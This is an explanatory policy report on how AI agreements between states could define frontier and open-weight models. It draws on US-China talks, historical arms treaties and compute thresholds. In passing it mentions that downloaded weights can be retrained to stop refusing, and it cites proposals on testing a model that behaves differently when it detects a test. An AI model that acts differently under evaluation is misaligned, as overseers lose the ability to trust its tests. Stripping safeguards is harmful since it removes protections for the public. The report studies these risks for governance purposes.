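# How AI agreements between states define frontier models and open-weight release

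## What would states have to define, and what have they defined so far?

Since 2023 governments have addressed advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in declarations, a treaty and talks between the United States and China, but they have not settled which systems a limit would apply to. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The same day Trump told NBC that both men thought guardrails for AI were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what a minimal basis meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which used information from Reuters. A day later Trump announced "joint guardrails" at the White House. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had announced what they would look like, when the two sides would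 negotiate them or how they would apply.

An agreement between states restricts only the things, actors and acts that its scope clause covers. For AI, much of the difficulty is in defining two categories, frontier models and open-weight models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, but each law or proposal defines the category differently. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download.

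### Models and their weights

A language model is a very large calculation. Software cuts a text into short pieces and turns them into numbers. The model combines these with its stored numbers, the weights, and produces a probability for every piece that might come next. The software picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

Training sets the weights. The developer starts from random values, has the model predict the next piece of an existing text, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeating this over trillions of pieces takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Running the finished model doesn't change the weights, and producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation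 used in training.

The developer ends up with a file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's knowledge or train it further, for instance to stop it from refusing certain requests. The altered version is called a derivative model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send requests to a service. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies, sell access to their leading models this way. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical comparison of release policies, describes how the two arrangements differ in practice. The provider of a hosted service can monitor use, cut off a customer and withdraw the model. People who download weights can inspect and adapt the model, but they can also modify its safeguards directly, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Commey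 uses "open weights" to mean broadly downloadable parameters (another word for weights), whether or not the developer also publishes its data and training code. Developers can also stage a release, giving selected users a model before everyone else.

A government that discovers a danger in a closed model can order the company to switch it off, but open weights cannot be recalled once they are published. An agreement's rules on open-weight models therefore have to take effect before publication, and the officials applying them must know beforehand which models the rules cover.

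### One clause, four missing terms

Suppose two states sign a treaty whose only operative sentence is "No party shall permit the release of a dangerous frontier model." A company headquartered in country A then trains a model in a data centre in country B. It uses the model internally from January, sells access to a hundred business customers from March, supplies a copy to A's defence ministry in April and publishes the weights in September. In October, a university in country C trains the published model further and posts its own version. Did anyone break the treaty, and if so, when?

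"Frontier" describes a model in comparison with others, so which models qualify changes over time. If rivals overtake the company by September, its model will have been a frontier model when the customers got it but not when the public did. A treaty could avoid this by covering every model above a fixed threshold, such as an amount of training compute, but it would then keep covering models after they had become commonplace. To define "dangerous", states would have to choose a test, decide who runs it, and decide whether the tester tries the model with its refusals in place or removed. They would also need to decide whether the university's version counts as the same model, a new one, or a new one only if the changes were large.

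The model was released in March if release means making it available to anyone outside the company, and in September if it means publishing the weights. Neither definition covers the internal use that began in January, although the company's staff may have had access to the model's full abilities for two months before March.

*The responsible actor.* The sentence is addressed to states, but a company made the release. Country A has authority over the company and Country B over the machines, while the file may be hosted in a third country. "Permit" is also unclear. It could cover only releases a state has licensed, or any release it fails to prevent. Under the second reading, a government with no AI law would be in breach through inaction.

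States would have to define which uses the treaty excludes. If it excludes military use, the transfer in April is lawful, and A may not even have to report it. If it excludes research, the university can post its version. Such exclusions can permit more than the drafters intended, because the company may give an army the same file it sells to everyone else.

The same treaty sentence would stop different companies depending on how states read "release". A state whose leading companies keep their weights private would benefit if the word meant publishing weights. A state whose companies publish their weights would prefer a capability test that treats hosted services and downloads alike.

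Diplomats often settle on vague terms because precise ones would end the negotiation, and for some purposes vagueness does little harm. Two governments that promise to warn each other of serious accidents can manage with a loose definition of "serious", since an unnecessary warning is only a minor nuisance. Vague terms are a bigger problem in a ban, because obeying it reduces a company's revenue and may cause a country to lose its lead. Every party therefore has a motive to read the terms narrowly, and loose wording makes that easy.

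### Whom an agreement binds

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a treaty binding under international law on the states that consent to it, whatever its title. A state that breaks a treaty faces legal claims from the other parties. Companies are normally bound only once a state has passed a law or issued an order to carry out its obligation.

A political declaration commits the governments that endorse it, but not legally, so a government that ignores it loses only some credibility. A dialogue commits its participants to even less, perhaps only to meeting again. Officials can use a dialogue to prepare a treaty or to avoid negotiating one.

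In a company commitment, the developer makes the promise and can usually revise it. Governments may host the signing, but they take on no obligations to each other. Trump obtained such a commitment in September 2026, when technology industry representatives accepted a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. China cannot hold an American company to that code, and the code cannot bind Chinese companies.

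Trump's announcement of 20 November did not specify whether "guardrails" meant a treaty, a joint declaration, or parallel promises by companies in each country.

### What the multilateral texts cover

The Bletchley Declaration contains the closest thing to a shared description of a frontier model. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed it at a summit in England in November 2023. It places the "frontier" at highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". It also includes narrower systems that could cause comparable harm. The companies that signed commitments in Seoul in May 2024 reused much of this wording.

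The declaration's wording describes frontier models but does not work as a definition, because it names no measure of capability and no body to apply one. The word "today's" is also ambiguous. If it refers to November 2023, the frontier now includes a large number of models, many of which anyone can download. If it means the time of reading, only a handful of models qualify at once, and each stops qualifying as better ones appear. This did not trouble the signatories, who had prohibited nothing and had promised to cooperate on research and keep meeting.

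The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention is a treaty, and its second article defines an "artificial intelligence system" as, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both a program that ranks job applications and the most capable model in the world. The drafters did not need a separate category for frontier models because they were concerned with effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They also left national security largely outside the convention. China took no part in the negotiations.

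China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and the founding states agreed on it in July 2026. The Chinese government presented it as a body for sharing the benefits of AI, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries and coordinating governance. The 2025 proposal did not define a frontier model. The founding agreement may not contain a definition either, because an organisation can begin work with a list of members and a budget and define categories of model later, when it decides to regulate something.

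The United Nations has so far focused on shared vocabulary. At a special summit on AI safety that it held with Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, the organisers sought common principles that countries could adapt, not a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax. Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to work out a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he also called for comparable assessments and common terminology. That request is modest, but the imaginary treaty above lacks common terminology. Two days later, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement that recognised a need for international cooperation on AI. UDN's *中荷外長會晤 雙方認可有必要開展人工智慧國際合作* mentions no category of model.

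### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials had met once on AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024, before the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Trump told journalists on 21 May that he had discussed safeguards with Xi, and that Xi saw the two countries as the only serious competitors (Guldogan (2026), *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*).

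The first session took place in September, and China's Commerce Ministry described it as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. Because the same officials also negotiate tariffs, either side could offer concessions on an AI definition in exchange for concessions on trade.

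A summit in Washington followed within days. By the American account, it produced a standing dialogue, to meet again by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel but have been less clear about when it would be used. Before the summit, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the idea as notification of AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House fact sheet afterwards referred only to "SI incidents", and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that it gave no test for what counts as one. In November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents". After the Shenzhen meeting, the mechanism's scope and operation were still unclear, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits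 Times) reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore it. That is a step back from September's language, unless the reporters chose a more cautious phrase.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the two governments use different terms in public. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News attributed that claim to the White House alone (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the same forum the China-US AI Dialogue (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026), and its spokesman Guo Jiakun used only "artificial intelligence" in his remarks on 28 September (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026).

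The choice between the two meanings of "superintelligence" (SI) is a matter of taste in a press release, but it would affect what a treaty covers. Neither meaning singles out frontier models. Researchers have long used the word for a system that far surpasses people in almost every field, so a treaty on SI might cover no existing model. If the treaty instead used the word as the American administration does, it would cover all AI, including spam filters.

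The talks came closest to the subject of the imaginary clause in a speech that Bessent gave in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The quoted phrase defines neither "advanced models" nor "release". An exchange of practices doesn't need those definitions, since each side can bring whatever tests it likes. Gilad Abiri went further in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published in Caixin on 24 November, proposing that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a requirement would need both governments to agree on who counts as a developer, which systems are covered and when release occurs.

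Some specialists think it is too early for that. At a Brookings Institution discussion in October, which China Daily covered, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework at this stage. He argued that the two countries perceive the risks differently and that the data for such a negotiation do not exist. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with limited sharing about incidents, some of it from public information, before anyone negotiates detailed disclosure duties. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges were possible without binding restraints, for example on how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. These proposals are sensible for a first stage, and technical exchanges might eventually produce the shared measurements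 that a definition needs, but none of the proposals would restrain a release in the meantime.

The November meeting produced little in writing. In its readout, Beijing called for more coordination on safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. No written statement included the understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two sides had scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but no outcome is publicly known.

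### The G20 before Miami

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the Miami summit of the G20, the group of the largest economies. The American hosts had already narrowed what the group might agree to. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House official announced at the start of September that Washington would press members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. Later that month, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, applied the same view to the talks with China, writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

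G20 ministers reached a consensus statement on 2 September in North Carolina. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists its six pillars: pro-innovation policy, opportunity and prosperity, workforce training, intellectual property, standards, and investment in supply chains. The headings include neither frontier models nor the release of weights. The standards pillar is the most likely to lead to a definition of frontier models, since a technical standard for testing advanced models would have to specify which models to test.

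Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in Miami, wants an accord on AI at the summit it will host in Manchester in November 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has given Parliament four principles for it: human control, transparency about new discoveries in the laboratories, independent verification of how developers manage risk, and making the most of the benefits. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, drawing on reporting by Politico in early December, predicted that Miami would have no separate session on technology and that Britain would lobby in private instead. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs the parliamentary group on AI, said the principles need a great deal of work. That work clearly includes deciding which developers an independent verifier would visit. Burnham told Parliament that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards, but Jonathan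 Black, a former British negotiator at the G20, expects detailed discussions to begin only in 2027.

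## How have definitions decided what earlier treaties restrained?

States have written definitions of this kind for more than a century, for warships, missiles, poisons and, more recently, software. The wording often changed what they built, and some gaps in it took years to close.

### Building up to the line

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to end a race to build battleships. The text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited each power's total tonnage of "capital ships", a category meant for battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. For ships built from then on, the treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft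 carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches.

The treaty did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build with displacements up to 10,000 tons and guns up to 8 inches. A cruiser of 10,001 tons was legally a capital ship, and the treaty suspended almost all new construction of capital ships for ten years. If a ship's value to its navy rises with its displacement, the best permitted choice is a ship exactly at the limit. Even a navy that would have been content with 7,000 tons had reason to build to the limit, because its rivals were making the same calculation. *Treaty Cruiser*, a history of the type, describes the limits as both a ceiling and a floor for later designs, and as the start of a new race in place of the old one.

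The negotiators knew that they were leaving cruisers unlimited in number. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, had proposed at the opening session that the powers limit other classes of ship in similar proportions. Hall (1982) recounts in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation* that Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, objected because Britain needed large numbers of cruisers for its colonies and trade, whatever other navies had. The final treaty omitted the limit to secure Britain's signature.

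The treaty also shifted spending to aircraft carriers. Each power had a separate carrier quota, which was mostly unfilled in 1922. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, argue that these quotas did much to encourage carrier construction, partly because navies could convert battlecruiser hulls that they would otherwise have scrapped. The American *Lexington* and the Japanese *Akagi* began as such hulls. In 1921 a British committee heard younger officers argue that the capital ship no longer decided who commanded the sea, but it found the evidence insufficient. The powers therefore put their tightest limits on the weapon that most admirals still thought decisive, although carriers mattered more in the next war.

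The carrier definition also had a gap, because it covered only ships over 10,000 tons. Japan laid down a smaller carrier, the *Ryūjō*, in 1929. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the definition to any carrier, "whatever its displacement".

Cruisers were harder to limit. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed after France and Italy refused to attend and the other powers could not agree on how to divide the tonnage. In London three years later, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits, but France and Italy did not. The agreement separated cruisers with a gun above 6.1 inches from the rest, and capped the more heavily armed ships at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. The United States had arrived with plans for twenty-three 8-inch cruisers, according to *The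 Naval Treaty*, a newspaper report of the time, and Britain dropped three from its programme. But some of the new limits were higher than what the powers already had, as Peace Economy Project points out, so they still had room to build.

Before the treaty took effect, the American government noticed an ambiguity in Article 19, which dealt with replacing old ships within each "category". If "category" meant cruisers as a whole, a navy could scrap a cruiser with 6-inch guns and replace it with one carrying 8-inch guns. The United States exchanged notes with Japan in May and Britain in June, and all three governments confirmed that the word also covered the two groups within the cruiser category. They settled the question in a few weeks because no one yet had a ship under construction that depended on the other reading.

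The new limits, like the old ones, shaped the ships that were built. Japan built the *Mogami* class of cruisers with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, then replaced those with 8-inch guns after leaving the treaty system. The London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan designed torpedo boats to fit within the exemption and loaded them with so many weapons that one capsized in 1934.

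### Leaving "heavy" undefined

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) led to an Interim Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union in May 1972, which froze construction of fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to The Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States then had 1,054 launchers, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618 in operation or under construction.

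A freeze on launchers achieves less if a state can put larger missiles in them, because a larger missile can carry more warheads. Article II, quoted in *1972 SALT I* (1972), therefore prohibits converting launchers for "light" ICBMs, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for "heavy" ICBMs of later types. The Americans were most worried about the SS-9, then the largest Soviet missile. The article does not define "light" or "heavy".

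The American delegation asked for a definition of a heavy missile, but the Soviet delegation refused. The Americans then issued their own statement that they would consider a missile heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile in service on either side, the Soviet SS-11. The two sides did agree not to increase the dimensions of silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent, but they didn't specify whether this applied to depth, diameter or both. Increasing both by 15 per cent increases a silo's volume by about half, since 1.15 cubed is roughly 1.52.

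In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing SS-11s with the SS-19, which weighed about twice as much at launch, lifted roughly three times the payload and carried six warheads. The SS-19 was a heavy missile under the American statement, but that statement bound only the United States, and American officials later accepted that the deployment broke no obligation. Critics in the United States were still angry. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that Moscow had deliberately left terms ambiguous to suit systems that it was developing or about to test. The Heritage Foundation was an advocate in that debate, but the SS-19 fits its explanation well. The explanation omits, however, that Washington signed knowing that "heavy" was undefined, because it wanted the freeze.

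The two sides had no agreed definition of a heavy ICBM for seven years. An American paper filed with the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) listed the definition as unresolved but negotiable. The SALT II treaty of 1979 defined a missile as heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly, its payload) exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed "as of the date of signature", according to the text published in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. By then the heaviest light missile was the SS-19, so the missile that had caused the dispute became the upper limit for light missiles.

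SALT II's definition compared missiles with those that existed on a fixed date, so the standard could not rise with each new missile. The Bletchley Declaration also compares AI models with existing ones, but it sets no date for the comparison. The United States never ratified SALT II, although both governments said for some years that they would respect its limits.

### Defining by purpose

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The definition has no equivalent of the 10,000-ton line.

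The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit, but the ban itself extends to unlisted chemicals. Chlorine is unlisted because industry uses it in enormous quantities, yet a bomb filled with chlorine is a chemical weapon, and investigators have confirmed such attacks in Syria. The nerve agent used in the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, belonged to the Novichok group, which was not on the schedules at the time. Using it was already a breach, and in 2019 the parties added Novichok agents to the schedules so that the declaration rules would apply too.

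The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons mainly by their purpose, so a designer of new poisons gains little by making ones that are not on its lists. Disputes arise instead over which purposes are permitted. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid-based gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia regarded this as law enforcement, which the convention permits but does not define. The parties did not decide until 2021, by a divided vote, that law enforcement does not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

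Purpose is also difficult to prove, so the convention uses the types and quantities of chemicals as evidence. A laboratory can explain having a few grams of a nerve agent, but not a tonne.

### Exclusions with several conditions

A cluster munition scatters small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, begins with a broad definition: a conventional munition designed to disperse explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) then excludes a munition that meets all of the following conditions:

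- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The exclusion covers Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, which each release two sensor-guided submunitions against armoured vehicles. Germany, France and Sweden all joined the convention, and the drafters may well have written the conditions with those shells in mind.

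Even so, the convention required some of its supporters to give up weapons they wanted. Britain had hoped to keep the M85, a bomblet with a self-destruct device that was supposed to leave very few duds. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, clearance teams found that around a tenth of the M85s there had failed. A rule that accepted any self-destruct device would have permitted the M85. But the final text also required weapons to carry only a few submunitions, each of them heavy and fitted with a sensor, and Britain gave up the M85.

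Governments outside the convention preferred a different definition of what to ban. The United States supported a separate protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. This cut-off would have removed old stock that armies were likely to retire anyway. Negotiations on the protocol collapsed in 2011.

### Catching the defenders

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not a treaty, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each applies the lists through its own export laws. In December 2013 the 41 member states added an entry on "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments.

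The entry defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software also had to be able to extract or modify data, or to change a program's normal path of execution so that the program would run instructions from outside. Members controlled the systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

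People who repair software do much of the same work as people who break into it. A researcher who finds a flaw often proves it by writing code that makes the program run instructions supplied from outside, and then sends the details to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is abroad, that could count as exporting controlled technology. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the entry in 2015, many security companies and researchers objected, and the department did not put the proposal into effect. That same year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the complexity of the export rules.

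The United States went back to the other members, and in December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to cyber incidents. They also narrowed "operation" and "communication" to "command and control". The revision kept the technical description but took account of purpose, which the first version had ignored. It took four years, although nobody had intended to regulate defensive work.

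### A ban on weapons that few would build

The opposite error is to define a category so narrowly that almost nothing belongs to it. In April 2018 China submitted a position paper to talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The paper listed five basic characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal; they operate without human intervention or control during the entire task; nobody can terminate them once they have started; they kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets; and they learn from their environment and expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

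Few armies would want a weapon with all five. A system with an off switch would fall outside the definition, as would one that could distinguish a tank from an ambulance. The laws of war would generally already prohibit a weapon that strikes regardless of its target. That same month, China said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. Under the paper's definition, such a ban would have required China to give up very little and would not have restricted the drones and other systems that its industry was developing. A 2022 Chinese paper used much the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and classed the rest as acceptable.

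A common alternative definition requires only one of these elements. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. This definition covers weapons with off switches and weapons that never learn. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike or when.

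The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The same experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text without settling its legal status.

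Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that countries still disagree over definitions and military uses of autonomous weapons. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the Swiss chair said that the new mandate would help determine which of these weapons to ban and which to permit under regulation. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons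 that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricting the others.

### Why the same effects recur

A state that joins an agreement keeps its ambitions and will pursue them in whatever ways the text leaves open. A numerical limit gives it a reason to build the largest version allowed. Private firms have at least as strong a motive to build up to a limit as navies had. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that if a limit on AI loosened once developers met some condition, companies would work hard to meet that condition regardless of the intent behind it.

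Governments tend to dispute words that affect a project one of them is already planning. The Soviet Union had a reason to refuse a definition of "heavy", while all three governments could settle "category" by letter. When a government refuses to define a particular word, the other side should ask what that government is building. Whether to sign anyway depends on how much the rest of the agreement is worth.

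Treaty definitions cover too much when they describe what a thing does but the harm depends on who uses it and why. Adding a purpose test helps, but someone must then judge purposes, and states can interpret the permitted purposes broadly.

Governments will often support a ban that spares their own programmes, and the way a definition joins its conditions shows how much it spares. If a ban applies only to things with features A "and" B "and" C, each added feature narrows it. China's list works this way. The capital-ship definition joined size and gun calibre with "or", so it covered a ship that met either condition. In the cluster munitions convention, "and" joins the conditions for exclusion from the ban, so each added condition widens the ban. A treaty can also spare a programme by name. The London treaty generally limited submarines to 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns, with a small allowance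 for larger boats, but let France keep one it had already launched, of 2,880 tons with 8-inch guns. This blatantly favoured France, but it exempted only one submarine, whereas stretching the general definition to fit that submarine would have let every navy build more like it.

An agreement that spares a programme can still have value, since states rarely sign away what they value most. A useful test is what each supporter would have to stop doing. The cluster munitions convention required Britain to destroy weapons that its army wanted to keep, whereas China would probably have had nothing to destroy under its own 2018 definition of autonomous weapons.

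### Where the comparison with AI fails

Warships were scarce and hard to hide, so the powers in Washington could list by name the ships each would keep and agree to sink the others, break them up or convert them into targets, generally within eighteen months. This approach would not work for published weights, because nobody can recall them. A quota on copies would also restrain little, because copying weights costs almost nothing.

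The Chemical Weapons Convention's method is also weaker when applied to AI models, because they can be copied. Inspectors can infer something about purpose from a tonne of nerve agent, but they can't do the same from the number of copies of a model, because a hospital, a software company and a criminal can all use the same file.

A ship's abilities could change after launch, but only slowly and in a dockyard, so the Washington treaty restricted refits. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines, but could make almost no change to its main guns. People who hold an AI model's weights can extend its abilities without any such facility, by training it further, connecting it to other software or giving it more computing time for each problem. A model that was below a capability threshold at release may exceed it a year later, in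 the hands of someone who was not party to any agreement.

What a fixed limit allows also changes over time. A 10,000-ton cruiser built in 1936 was somewhat better than one built in 1922. The gains are much faster in AI, where a developer could produce a more capable model every year without using more computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic step) and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24. They acknowledge that better algorithms and data rapidly increase what a developer can achieve with the same amount of computation, so models trained at the permitted maximum may be much more capable by the time such a treaty takes effect. Finke reaches the same view, and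 concludes that a cap on computation would not pause AI development even if it were set below the amounts that developers commonly use.

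## How does a limit on training compute pick out frontier models?

A developer decides how much computation to use before training a model, but learns what the model can do only after training. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In an essay on their draft treaty, MIRI says it would prefer to limit abilities directly, but that a dangerous model might be impossible to contain by the time anyone had tested it. The draft therefore limits training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

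Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, also has practical advantages for lawmakers. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that every developer needs it, that it is an objective quantity, and that officials can estimate it in advance and check it later. Large amounts require thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. In 2023 OpenAI suggested starting with a threshold on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be the best option then available.

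Compute is a useful measure only if it tracks ability. Researchers have found that when developers use more compute to train larger models on more data, the models' error in predicting the next piece of text falls along a fairly smooth curve. The curve doesn't show how much compute a model needs to gain a particular practical ability. It also applies only if training methods and data quality stay the same, and MIRI acknowledges that they have not.

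### Working out the total

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, or weights, used to process each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Tokens are the short pieces into which software cuts a text. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more, for a total of six.

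Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 followed in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only about 37 billion of them, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

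An official who put all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters into the formula would get 6.0 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high, and would wrongly conclude that the model took more compute to train than Llama.

Where a developer keeps N and D secret, an outsider can sometimes estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice and the length of the run. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a developer achieves 40 per cent of that, it needs about 2,900 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and about 29,000 to reach 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses prices of $24,000 to $48,000 per chip, including servers and networking. At those prices, the larger cluster would cost roughly $0.7 billion to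 $1.4 billion.

### Where laws and drafts draw the line

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set the first compute threshold of this kind. It required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The following month xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates to have passed 10^26. So probably no model released while the order was in force had passed its main threshold.

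The order's threshold of 10^26 operations remained in use after the order ended. California, New York and Illinois use it in their laws on frontier models, although California reserves its heavier duties for developers above a revenue limit. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered a modified version of such a model if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule of January 2025 that the Trump administration abandoned, also used 10^26, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes.

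The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and a weaker consequence. If a developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or expecting to, and explain how it made its estimate. The developer may argue that its model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission has been able to accept or reject such arguments since August 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

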